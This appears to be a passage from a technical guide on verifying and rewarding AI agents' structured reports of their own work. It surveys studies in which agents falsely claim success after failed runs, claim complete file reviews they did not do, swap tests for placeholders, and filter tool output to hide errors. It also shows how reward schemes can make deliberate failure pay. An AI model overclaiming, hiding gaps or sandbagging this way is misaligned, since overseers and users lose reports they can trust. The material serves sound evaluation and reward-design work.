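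The status check misses any fault that the tests miss. In another of Gao's Django cases, a user wanted a call to `flush()` on a certain object to send waiting text immediately. One model made every write send its text immediately and left `flush()` doing nothing. The official test wrote some text, called `flush()`, wrote more text and then checked only whether text had been sent at any point, so the patch passed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier events just before the call to `flush()`, the patch failed. The patch also crashed on output objects that had worked before. A checker with the right command, exit code, test count and revision would have accepted this patch, and only a better test could have caught the fault.

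### The checker's output

Run on the careless report, the checker returns one result for each field, together with the facts it used:

```json
{
  "actions": {"result": "match"},
  "files_changed": {
    "result": "mismatch",
    "precision": 1.0,
    "recall": 0.67,
    "missing": ["test_invoice.py"],
    "extra": []
  },
  "tests_run": {
    "result": "match",
    "command": "pytest",
    "exit_code": 1,
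    "tests": 42,
    "revision": "v2",
    "final_revision": "v2"
  },
  "outcome_status": {
    "result": "mismatch",
    "claimed": "succeeded",
    "found": "partly_succeeded",
    "not_met": ["R2"]
  }
}
```

The agent reported the actions and tests correctly, but it left out one file and overstated the result. A reviewer would most want to open the omitted file, because it contains the rewritten test.

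The longer schema adds fields that only the agent can fill in. The checker can compare the list of requirements entry by entry, and it can search the log for any check listed under `checks_not_made` that the agent did run. It should mark doubts and notes as "not checked", because a blank result could look like approval.

### Claims that go out of date

The revision rule is simple but harsh. If a test counts only when it ran on the final version, then correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation cancels every earlier result. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, offer a finer rule. Their tool, Assay, records each claim in a fixed form, as a tuple (an ordered list of parts) written $c = (p, S_c, \sigma, \beta, e, a, t)$. Suppose the invoice agent had run the refund tests before changing anything. The claim would have these parts:

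| Part | Meaning | Value for the refund tests |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | The kind of claim | Tests pass |
| $S_c$ | The modules (units of code) it covers | The refund code |
| $\sigma$ | How much other code the claim depends on | Everything that the refund code imports |
| $\beta$ | Fingerprints of that code when the check ran | Those of v0 |
| $e$ | The evidence | Command, exit code 0, number of tests, fingerprint of the full output |
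| $a$ | Who made the claim | The agent |
| $t$ | The time | When the tests ran |

Assay fills in the evidence from what it observed when the command ran, so the agent does not write that part. If the command fails, the tool keeps the claim and marks it as failed.

The fingerprint determines when a claim goes out of date, or "stale". For a module $m$ that imports modules $m_1, \ldots, m_k$, a simplified version is

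$$\hat{h}(m) = H\big(h(m),\ \hat{h}(m_1),\ \ldots,\ \hat{h}(m_k)\big)$$

Here $h(m)$ is the fingerprint of the module's own files and $H$ is the function that combines fingerprints. Because each combined fingerprint includes those of the imported modules, a change to any module that $m$ imports, directly or indirectly, also changes $\hat{h}(m)$. A claim is fresh if the stored fingerprint of every module it covers still matches the current one, and stale otherwise.

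In the invoice run, the refund code takes its amount from the cart. When the agent edits `cart.py`, the refund code's fingerprint changes and the claim that the refund tests pass becomes stale. If the agent had been required to renew stale claims before filing its report, it would have had to rerun the refund tests. The record would then have shown a pass before the edit and a failure after it, which would have given the agent good reason to drop its guess that the failure was unrelated.

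Tiwari and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones on five public code projects, using random sets of four edited modules. When each claim depended only on its own module's files, the tool missed between 23% and 68% of the claims that needed a new check. When each claim depended on the whole project, the tool had to recheck every claim. With the fingerprint above, it had to recheck between 7.9% and 81.9% of claims, depending on how tightly the parts of a project depended on one another. The method relies on finding every import, but for most languages Assay looks for imports with text patterns, which can miss some. A claim may then stay marked as fresh when it needs a new check.

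Assay also runs three plausibility checks on a claim that tests pass. The command must look like a test runner for the right language, it must have produced some output, and it must not have run fewer tests than earlier evidence showed unless a person approved the drop. In a scripted trial, the last rule stopped an agent that had broken the code and put a placeholder in place of the test that would have caught the error. The rule would not detect the rewritten test in the invoice run, because 42 tests ran both times. Tiwari and colleagues suggest recording each test's identity, which would catch swapped tests but not a changed expected value.

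Assay blocked all nine dishonest or careless behaviors in these trials and passed all three honest ones. The same people designed the behaviors and the checks, and no language model took part, which weakens the result. The designers describe the checks as testing whether evidence is plausible, not whether it is sufficient.

### Valid evidence for the wrong claim

A designer might try to make free-text claims checkable by requiring each one to point to its evidence. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes EC-Agent, a system that does this for agents that answer questions from documents. Each claim comes with a receipt that contains the claim's exact position in the agent's output, the quoted source passage with its fingerprint, the version of the source, and a fingerprint of all the agent's steps in order. One further fingerprint covers all of these. A verifier can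 then detect if somebody alters the quote, reorders the steps or attaches the claim to a different run.

Hu and colleagues tested the combined fingerprint by trying to move claims to places where they did not belong. The system caught 18% of these attempts when it kept the citation and the log separately, 23% when the two shared a run number, and 99% with the combined fingerprint. A developer who stores test output and reports in separate places should expect the same weakness, since a passing result from one run could end up attached to another run's report.

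However, a receipt can be valid even if its evidence does not support the claim. Hu and colleagues took 16 valid receipts and altered each in ten ways. Nine of the alterations tampered with the receipt's structure, and the verifier rejected all 144 of the resulting receipts. The tenth replaced the claim with one that shared words with the passage but did not follow from it, and the verifier accepted all 16. The verifier's simple support rule passes a claim if at least half of the claim's words appear in the evidence, so "all refund tests passed" would count as supported by a log line reading "1 of 12 refund tests passed".

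A stricter rule that also looks for conflicts accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims in a set of 384 human-labeled pairs of claims and passages, compared with 32.3% for the word rule. On kinds of error that neither rule had been tuned on, the stricter rule accepted 9.4%. For this reason, Hu and colleagues report support separately from the validity of the receipt. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review tool. They treat the log records, which a program extracts exactly, as evidence, and the links between records and claims, which a model chooses, as interpretation.

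A typed field avoids most of this difficulty, since comparing two numbers takes no judgment about meaning. Receipts are more useful for the free-text fields, where a reviewer can at least use them to find the right log entry.

### When the checker is wrong

Exact checkers make errors too, and Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gives an unusually clear account of two. Ghosh ran Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, once on each of 40 coding tasks that required a written report. A program compared the agent's claims that tests passed with a protected log of the test runs, and it counted two false claims. Ghosh then read the records and found two faults in the program:

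- It took the exit code of a compound command as the test result. When the agent ran the tests and then printed a file in the same command, the exit code came from the printing, which succeeded, so the program counted a failed test run as a pass.
- It looked for claims with a list of words and misread some sentences. One of these was about a copy of the tests, and another was about an expected value that the agent had "changed to" a different one. The program took both to mean that the tests passed.

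After Ghosh corrected both faults, the count of false claims in the same 40 runs rose to five. In each of these runs, the agent wrote a report claiming that the tests passed, then ran the tests, and they failed. The original program had flagged only one of the five and had also raised a false alarm. All five agents corrected their reports before finishing, so no final report contained a false claim. The program's faults mattered because Ghosh had decided in advance to propose a larger study if there were at least three false claims.

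A schema prevents misread sentences because it records the agent's claim as a value, but the checker can still make the exit-code error when it reads the log. It can avoid this by running the test command by itself or by reading the results file that many test runners can produce. Checking the test count also helps, since an exit code of 0 is suspect if the output lists a failure.

Developers can look for such faults before training starts by altering correct reports one value at a time, as Hu and colleagues did, and seeing which changes the checker misses. They can also compare a sample of the checker's verdicts with the raw log, which is how Ghosh found both errors. The sample should include runs where the checker found nothing wrong, since it had missed four of the five premature claims.

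### Two cases from real sessions

One session that Yang and colleagues describe shows what these fields can catch. The agent cut the output of Biome, a code-quality tool, down to its "Checked" line and reported "All clean." despite a formatting error.

When an agent pipes a tool's output through a filter, the shell normally returns the filter's exit code, which is 0 if the filter finds a matching line. Yang and colleagues do not give the exit code, but a checker that relied on it might well have confirmed the claim. The full command, which shows the filter, and the number of failures would have caught the problem. The line that remained gives no count of errors, so the number of failures stays empty, and the checker should return "unsupported" for "All clean." If the software then ran Biome without the filter, it would find the error and could change the verdict to "false".

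Keeping full output is risky because logs can contain secrets. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 log records, spread over 16 of their 45 sessions. Assay avoids this problem by storing only a fingerprint of the output, but nobody can recover a missing error message from it. It seems best to extract the counts while the output is still available, remove anything that looks like a secret, and keep the rest long enough to investigate mismatches.

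In the other session, the agent pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy", although the health result was for an older commit (a saved version of the code). The `revision` field on the check would have contained the older commit and `final_revision` the new one, so comparing the two strings would have caught the error. The correct status was "unverified", since the new version had not yet started.

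This works only if the revision comes from the service itself. If the software fills in the field with whatever version is in the agent's working folder, both fields will show the new commit and the checker will confirm a false claim. The same problem can arise whenever a check runs outside the agent's workspace, such as on a test server or in a customer's browser.

### Why each field needs its own score

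Checking only the outcome status, which most readers look at first, can miss a lot even when every verdict is correct, as in Gao's study. Gao gave two models archived records of test runs and scored their verdict on each check, the facts they reported, and whether they claimed more than the evidence allowed. The experiment used 16 checks, with complete or missing records and with or without the text of the original bug report. This produced 128 responses, and 122 of them delivered a verdict.

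A checker that looked only at the verdict would have given those 122 responses a perfect score. One that scored each part would have found a fault in 27 of them, or about 22%, because 16 had wrong facts and 11 claimed too much. A response can also have the right facts but the wrong verdict. In Gao's study with thirteen tasks, one model in one condition reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the right verdict in only 32. In the other eight of those 40, it wrongly declined to give a verdict.

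These models were interpreting records that Gao supplied, not describing their own work, and the 16 checks came from only nine groups of tasks. The rates may therefore be quite different for agents reporting on their own runs. Even so, an average over all fields can hide errors of this kind. The careless invoice report gets two of its four fields exactly right. A report with the correct files and status but the wrong counts of actions and tests would get the same score, but would be much less likely to mislead a reviewer.

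Separate scores also limit the damage from a faulty checker. An exit-code error like Ghosh's would corrupt the score for test results, and perhaps the status that depends on it, but not the scores for files and actions. A developer who has kept the reports and logs can apply a corrected check without running the agent again, as Ghosh did when rescoring all 40 runs.

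## Measuring what agents report before any training

Once the checker works, a developer should first run it on reports from an agent that has had no training on reports. This gives a baseline error rate for each field, which can later be compared with a trained agent's. Published rates vary too much to replace this measurement. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of coding reports, and in the studies below, the share of failed runs that ended with a claim of success ranges from 3% to 90%.

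### Taking the baseline

The developer needs a set of tasks whose outcomes a program can check, and should keep those tasks out of later training. The agent attempts each task several times, with the same schema and instructions that the trained agent will get. The instructions should match because the pilot study of delegation contracts found that demanding evidence can greatly change an untrained agent's report. After each run, the checker determines the outcome without reading the report. The developer then counts how often each reported status occurs with each outcome, and puts the counts in a table called a cross-tabulation.

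Whether a run succeeded has to be judged from the environment state, because a failed run can look finished. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows such as retail and insurance, examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 80.88% of them, the agent had used at least one tool that changes data and then declared itself done without asking a question. In 67.24%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. Only a comparison with the expected database exposed the faults. In 77.61% of the failed attempts, the agent had left a wrong value in some field.

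Runs without a status need their own row in the table because they are neither honest nor false reports. In *CodeActionBench*, the robot-control benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 ended 70 of 75 attempts without an explicit claim.

Correct refusals also need their own row. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) counts a refusal as a correct resolution when the task's rules call for one, such as when the agent is asked to make an unauthorized update, but never as a completed task. If correct refusals and completed tasks were added together, an agent that refused everything could look useful. For tasks like these, a schema should probably have "refused" as a fifth outcome status.

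### A one-field report in AppWorld

AppWorld, the benchmark of personal-app tasks whose agents end by writing a success or fail status, shows what a very small structured report looks like in practice. A separate program tests whether the apps reached the right state. Advani took 8,190 published runs and counted the statuses for four agent designs, which are different ways of prompting a model and connecting it to the apps:

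| Agent design | Wrote "success" | Wrote "fail" | Wrote no status |
|---|---|---|---|
| `react` | 1,503 | 0 | 837 |
| `plan_exec` | 1,099 | 0 | 1,241 |
| `full_code_refl` | 1,224 | 293 | 823 |
| `ipfuncall` | 790 | 161 | 219 |

Advani excluded the first two designs, which had 2,602 reports of success and none of failure. Each report would look plausible by itself, and the fault appears only in the counts. The 3,120 runs without a status come from all four designs. Advani describes them as runs in which the agent stopped in the middle of a task.

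For the other two designs, Advani's counts of statuses and of failed runs together give the full cross-tabulation:

| Status | Task succeeded | Task failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 589 | 1,425 | 2,014 |
| Fail | 0 | 454 | 454 |
| Total | 589 | 1,879 | 2,468 |

Of the 1,879 failed runs, 1,425 (75.8%) reported success. A person reading the reports does not know which runs failed, so the first row would matter more to them. It shows that only 589 of the 2,014 success reports (29.2%) were correct. All 454 "fail" reports were correct.

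On the easiest tasks, agents claimed success in 88.2% of the failed runs that had a status, compared with 70.1% on the hardest. The share was 94.5% for the music app Spotify and 65.2% for Amazon. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when a task requires a concrete action such as placing an order. A developer who measures the baseline on only one kind of task could therefore get a misleading rate.

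AppWorld's runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all from 2024 or earlier. These models solved fewer than a quarter of the runs in the table. The 75.8% is good evidence that a status field can be badly wrong, but we can't infer much from it about how often a current agent's status would be wrong.

### Does a claim of success tell the reader anything?

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) measured a much more capable agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark where agents operate desktop programs such as spreadsheets and browsers. A task counted as solved if it scored at least 0.99 out of 1. The agent system, built on the model qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 tasks and failed 71. It claimed success in 331 runs, and 64 of those claims were false.

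Those 64 false claims produce three different rates, depending on the denominator:

- They make up 90% of the 71 failed runs, which measures how the agent behaves when it fails.
- They make up 19.3% of the 331 success claims. The other 80.7% is what *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of agents that make computer-aided designs, calls claim precision.
- They make up 17.7% of all 361 runs, which tells an operator how many false successes to expect.

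The agent's claim precision of 80.7% is barely above the base rate, the share of all tasks that it solves. The base rate is 290 out of 361, or 80.3%. For someone who already knows the base rate, reading the agent's claim of success raises the estimated chance that a run succeeded by only 0.4 percentage points.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, separates the two influences:

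$$\frac{P(\text{solved} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{failed} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{solved})}{P(\text{failed})} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{solved})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{failed})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the agent claims success when it has succeeded than when it has failed. A ratio of 1 means the claim carries no information. The stronger OSWorld agent claimed success in 267 of its 290 solved runs (92.1%) and in 64 of its 71 failed runs (90.1%), so its ratio is 1.02.

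Kumar and colleagues ran the same tasks with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller open model. It solved 113 tasks, a base rate of 31.3%. (They also quote 32.1%, based on a looser threshold of 0.9.) It claimed success 214 times and was right in 96, or 44.9%. Even so, its claims were more informative than the stronger agent's. Their likelihood ratio was 1.8, because the small model claimed success in only 118 of its 248 failed runs.

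The table also includes the AppWorld runs with a status and the three systems that *CodeActionBench* reports in most detail, one using GPT-6 Astra and two using Claude Opus. The ratios, and all the percentages outside the OSWorld rows, are calculated from the studies' counts.

| Agent | Runs | Base rate | Claim precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, two designs | 2,468 | 23.9% | 29.2% | 1.3 |
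| OSWorld, qwen3.7-plus system | 361 | 80.3% | 80.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 361 | 31.3% | 44.9% | 1.8 |
| Robot control, GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 73.3% | 94.7% | 6.5 |
| Robot control, Opus Reference | 75 | 49.3% | 73.5% | 2.8 |
| Robot control, Opus Claude Code | 75 | 45.3% | 73.2% | 3.3 |

The robot-control results are the most encouraging. GPT-6 Astra reported failure in 14 of its 20 failed attempts, claimed success in three and made no claim in three. The two Opus systems reported 36.8% and 29.3% of their failures. Agents can therefore file an informative status without specific training in reporting, at least on tasks where they can see whether the robot did what they wanted.

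Twenty failures are too few to give a stable baseline rate, however. Astra made false claims in three of them, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 5% to 36%. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks needs about 500 runs to produce 100 failures. Harder tasks produce failures faster, but the agent may report them differently.

### An unused option to report failure

The stronger OSWorld agent also had a tool for declaring failure, but never used it in roughly 9,100 calls to the model. In one failed run, it wrote in its reasoning, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then reported that it was done. Of the 64 false claims, 61 mentioned no obstacle.

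Kumar and colleagues count 142 admissions of failure by the weaker agent and conclude that greater capability removed agents' willingness to report trouble, but this conclusion needs caution. The weaker agent's 214 success claims and 147 runs that reached the 100-step limit add up to exactly 361, so the admissions probably came from runs that hit the limit. Some may be labels the software applied when the agent ran out of steps, rather than the agent's own judgment. Two agents are also too few to show a trend, and in the robot-control tests the system that solved the most tasks was the most candid about its failures.

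Run length affected the accuracy of the stronger agent's claims as well. They were right 88% of the time when made within ten steps, but only 41% of the time after fifty. A developer should break the baseline down by run length, since an average dominated by short runs could hide low accuracy on long ones, where a reader most needs the status.

### Measuring the same thing in prose

Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations. These models are newer than AppWorld's, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since released successors. Of the 1,730 failed runs, Advani's text patterns classified 616 (36%) as false successes and 44% as honest admissions, and could not classify the rest.

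False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. Advani hypothesizes that telecom's share was lower because the simulated customer can check the state of the device, which makes a false claim easier to expose. The evidence is limited, because only one domain worked this way and it had just 15 false successes. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that the requested action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

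These agents succeeded in 82.5% of all runs. Advani did not count how many successful runs ended with a claim of success, but if all of them did, claim precision would be at most 93%. The reports would still be somewhat informative, even though more than a third of the failed runs were reported as successes.

Where no checker exists, a developer might try using another model to spot false successes. Advani tested five judge models on a sample of 295 tau2-bench runs. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence, which Advani converted into a suspicion score. Advani evaluated the judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

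The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. The same judge scored 0.63 when given the full task specification. The judges tended to rate confidently worded runs as more complete. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with phrases of completion 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs with phrases of failure. Most of the judges are older models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so a current model may do better.

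The best judge reached only 0.54 on AppWorld, but that test is hard to interpret. All 200 runs had failed, half with a false "success" report and half with an honest "fail", and the judges saw only the calls to the apps. A perfect judge would have marked every run as failed and scored about 0.5.

A simple statistical classifier based on word patterns did better than the judges, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it had not seen in training. When it flagged a tenth of the runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half its flags were false alarms. It needed training runs with known outcomes, and its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when it moved between the airline and retail tasks. The classifier can help decide which reports a person should read first, but measuring the baseline still requires a checker.

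For the stronger OSWorld agent, predicting failure from a missing success claim gives an AUROC of 0.51, calculated from the counts above. Predicting it from the number of tokens the agent wrote gives 0.80, because failed runs tend to be longer.

### Admissions of failure are more reliable

In AppWorld the "fail" status was never wrong, and in the three robot-control systems 40 of 42 reports of failure were right. The written final reports in *AgentSWE* show the same pattern. The records contradicted nine of the 40 claims of completion (22.5%) and none of the 21 admissions of incomplete work. If the nine contradictions had fallen at random among the 61 reports, the chance that all of them would hit completion claims would be about 1.6%.

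Under a lenient rule, a report counted as unsupported only if the agent's own records (its actions, files and test feedback) contradicted it. An agent that honestly described its tests was not faulted if its product later failed hidden ones. In one contradicted report, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all citations resolving. In the previous round's feedback, both test cases had scored 5 out of 100, with no matching citations. AI tools proposed the labels and the researchers reviewed them.

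Part of the difference arises because a vague admission that some work remains is hard to contradict. And with 21 cases, a true error rate as high as 13% could still produce no errors. Still, the difference is in the same direction in all three sources, so a developer with little time for checking should spend it on claims of success.

Some contradictions concerned claims other than the status. In another contradicted *AgentSWE* report, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The report also left out four tasks whose scores had dropped in the version the model delivered.

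### Frontier agents describing their own work

An outcome status does not record whether the agent did every step requested. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this with five file-review jobs: a sprint-planning brief, a set of mathematical proofs, a security audit, an infrastructure review and a release check. In each job, the agent had to review a set of files that would fit in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and explain how it had scoped the review. Eight proprietary models ran in their companies' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

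A program searched the tool output for lines that occur in only one file. It counted a file as touched if the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents it starts) received even one such line from that file. Even by this generous standard, agents touched every file in only 366 of 1,140 runs (32.1%).

A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read what the agent had delivered, together with the list of files it had missed, and sorted the other 774 runs. In 409 of them (52.8%) the agent falsely claimed a complete review, in 213 (27.5%) it did not mention the gap, and in 152 (19.6%) it admitted the gap. The models differed in how they misreported:

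| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve models | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

A baseline has to count omissions as well as false claims. Grok-4.6 made eight false statements, by far the fewest of any model here, but when omissions are also counted, 62 of its 82 incomplete reviews (76%) would have misled the reader, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5.

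Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but readers of their reports knew to look further.

Agents did not report much more honestly when they did more of the work. In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring subagents raised the share of reviews that touched every file, but agents still reported 50.3% of the incomplete reviews as complete.

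These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have raised the rates for that model family.

### What a field does without training

In AppWorld, a status field did not prevent false reports, and the OSWorld agent ignored a tool made for declaring failure. Adding a status field may still change how often an agent misreports. None of these studies ran the same agent with and without the field, and the AppWorld and tau2-bench rates are not comparable because the models and tasks differ. A developer can test the field's effect during the baseline by randomly assigning runs to use either a status field or free text, and having people label the free-text reports.

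The field reliably makes errors countable, as in AppWorld. Smyth and colleagues needed a judge model to interpret each review. If their agents had filed a required list of reviewed files, a program could have compared it with the files they touched. Each of the 213 silent reviews would then have contained either a shorter list, which reveals the gap, or a false entry, which the program would catch. Some agents that now say nothing might well make a false entry, so adding the field could raise the number of false statements in a baseline even if the agents are no less honest than before.

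## Setting the reward for the report

To train an agent on its reports, a developer has to turn the checker's results into a number and combine it with the task reward. Several plausible ways of doing this teach the agent to claim success every time. Even a rule that rewards honesty can give the agent an incentive to fail on purpose if the task reward is too small.

### Four ways to combine the rewards

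A run that succeeds earns a task reward of $R$, and a run that fails earns 0. Suppose for now that the report contains only an outcome status, either "succeeded" or "failed". The table compares four rules with $R = 1$. The separate report reward adds 1 for a true status and subtracts 3 for a false one.

| Rule | Success, reported as success | Success, reported as failure | Failure, reported as success | Failure, reported as failure |
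|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Task reward, plus 1 for stating success | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Task reward only if the status is true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task reward, plus a separate report reward | 2 | −2 | −3 | 1 |

The task reward alone makes honest admissions rarer, because they appear in failed runs. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* that this side effect worked against admissions in all 517 groups of attempts where it could arise.

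Rewarding an agent for reporting success trains it to always report success, since the claim adds a point whatever happened. Few developers would write this rule deliberately, but a grader that favors confident reports has the same effect. Smyth and colleagues suggest that such graders may rate a report that admits partial coverage below one that claims completeness. They did not test whether this is why agents overclaim.

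Giving the task reward $R$ only when the reported status is true gives the agent no reward for admitting failure. If the agent has a probability $q$ of having succeeded, it expects $qR$ from claiming success and 0 from admitting failure, so it should still claim success every time. The rule also discards useful information about the work. If it required every field to be correct, a correct invoice fix whose report left out one changed file would get no more reward than a broken fix.

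Under the separate report reward, a failed run earns 1 for an honest status and loses 3 for a false one. This is the only rule in the table that rewards honesty after a failure. It won't help an agent that never admits failure, because it can reinforce only admissions that still occur in some runs.

Missing and unreadable reports need a score too. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a worked tutorial, gives 0 to any output that a program cannot read as JSON. That is sensible there because 0 is the lowest possible score. But if a false status carries a penalty of 3, an agent that doubts its work would do better to file nothing and score 0. The penalty for a missing report should therefore be at least as large as the penalty for a false one.

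### When "unverified" is the best status

Real agents are often unsure whether they succeeded, which is why the schema allows "unverified". Let $a$ be the reward for a correct definite status, $-b$ the reward for a wrong one, and $c$ the reward for "unverified". If the agent's chance of success is $q$, the expected report rewards are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{succeeded:} &\quad qa - (1-q)b \\
\text{failed:} &\quad (1-q)a - qb \\
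\text{unverified:} &\quad c
\end{aligned}
$$

"Succeeded" beats "unverified" when $q(a+b) - b > c$, and "failed" beats it when $a - q(a+b) > c$. The agent should therefore report

$$
\text{succeeded if } q > \frac{b+c}{a+b}, \qquad \text{failed if } q < \frac{a-c}{a+b},
$$

and "unverified" in between. With $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and $c = 0$, the limits are 0.75 and 0.25. At $q = 0.6$, "succeeded" has an expected reward of $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$ and "failed" has $0.4 - 1.8 = -1.4$, so "unverified" is best at 0.

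Researchers use similar arithmetic to train models to admit that they don't know an answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a rule that Chow published in 1970. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns $-\lambda$ and abstaining earns 0, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *TruthRL* (2025) uses rewards of +1, 0 and −1, and *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the limit at 0.5. Those rewards would not suit a status field, because with $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$ the limits for "succeeded" and "failed" are both 0.5, so "unverified" is never better than both.

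The value of $c$ also affects whether the agent tests its work. At $q = 0.6$ and $c = 0$, a decisive test raises the report reward from 0 to 1, because the agent can then report the correct status with certainty. At $c = 0.8$, the test adds only 0.2. A low $c$ is therefore better. An agent that ran the tests and still reports "unverified" should receive less than $c$.

The training software can undo these limits. The training formula in the opening section subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common version of the method, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose eight runs have the same task result, and seven report "unverified" and one "succeeded". After the division, the one definite status scores about +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whether the penalty was 1, 3 or 9. Che and colleagues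 show that the division moves the limit to 0.5 when definite answers are rare. Leaving out the division keeps the intended limits.

### When failing on purpose pays

An honest report of failure earns $a$, so an agent can guarantee that reward by failing on purpose. At $q = 0.6$, an agent that tries its best and reports "unverified" expects a total of $0.6R$, while one that abandons the task and reports "failed" earns $a = 1$. Deliberate failure therefore has the higher expected reward whenever $R$ is below $1/0.6$, or about 1.67, so the common choice of $R = 1$ is too small. This can happen without the agent planning it, because training will reinforce runs that give up early and say so if they score above the group's average.

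In general, let $V(q)$ be the expected report reward for the best status at $q$. An honest attempt earns $qR + V(q)$ and deliberate failure earns $a$, so failing pays when

$$R < \frac{a - V(q)}{q}.$$

For $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and $c = 0$:

| Chance of success $q$ | Best status | Expected report reward | Failing pays if $R$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Failed | 0.2 | 4.00 |
| 0.4 | Unverified | 0 | 2.50 |
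| 0.6 | Unverified | 0 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | Succeeded | 0.6 | 0.44 |

The incentive is strongest on hard tasks. Below $q = 0.25$ the best status is "failed", with $V(q) = a - q(a+b)$, and the limit on $R$ becomes exactly $a + b$. Deliberate failure therefore never pays if

$$R \ge a + b.$$

A quick test for this problem in any combined reward is to compare a successful run with a failed run that has the same report. The successful run should never earn less. When both reports give the status "failed", the successful run earns $R - b$ and the failed run earns $a$, so the test requires $R - b \ge a$, the same condition as before. In the first table these totals are −2 and 1, so the separate report reward fails the test at $R = 1$.

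The developer can raise $R$ or shrink the report reward. The limits of 0.75 and 0.25 depend only on the ratios of $a$, $b$ and $c$, so rewards of 0.2, −0.6 and 0 have the same limits. These rewards are safe with $R = 1$ because $a + b$ is 0.8, which is less than $R$. It is wise to leave a margin like this because, if the two options earn the same, any small penalty for long runs will make giving up the better option.

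With the same penalty $b$ for both errors, raising the success limit from 0.75 to 0.9 means raising $b$ from 3 to 9, which makes the condition harder to meet because $R$ must then be at least 10. Using different penalties for the two errors avoids this. If the penalty is 9 for a false "succeeded" and 3 for a false "failed", the limits are 0.9 and 0.25, and $R$ only needs to be at least 4, because only the penalty for a false "failed" enters the condition. The unequal penalties also suit most readers, for whom a false success is usually the more harmful error.

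Forecasting researchers encountered the same problem earlier. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warned that if a company runs a prediction market on whether its product will ship, employees may gain by sabotaging the product, and worked out which scoring rules avoid such incentives. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes scoring the action, then adding a forecast score too small to change which action is best. Keeping the report reward small relative to $R$ applies the same principle.

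### Scoring a stated probability

Instead of choosing a status, the agent can state its probability of success, $p$, as a number between 0 and 1. A scoring rule turns that number and the outcome into a reward. The rule is proper if the agent gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. With $y = 1$ for success and $y = 0$ for failure, and a weight $k$, the report reward is $-k(p-y)^2$. Its expected value is

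$$-k\left[q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2\right].$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the stated probability $p$ is $2k(q-p)$, which is 0 only at $p = q$, so the agent earns the most on average by honestly stating $q$. At $q = 0.6$ and $k = 1$, stating 0.6 earns −0.24 on average, stating 0.9 earns −0.33 and stating 1.0 earns −0.40.

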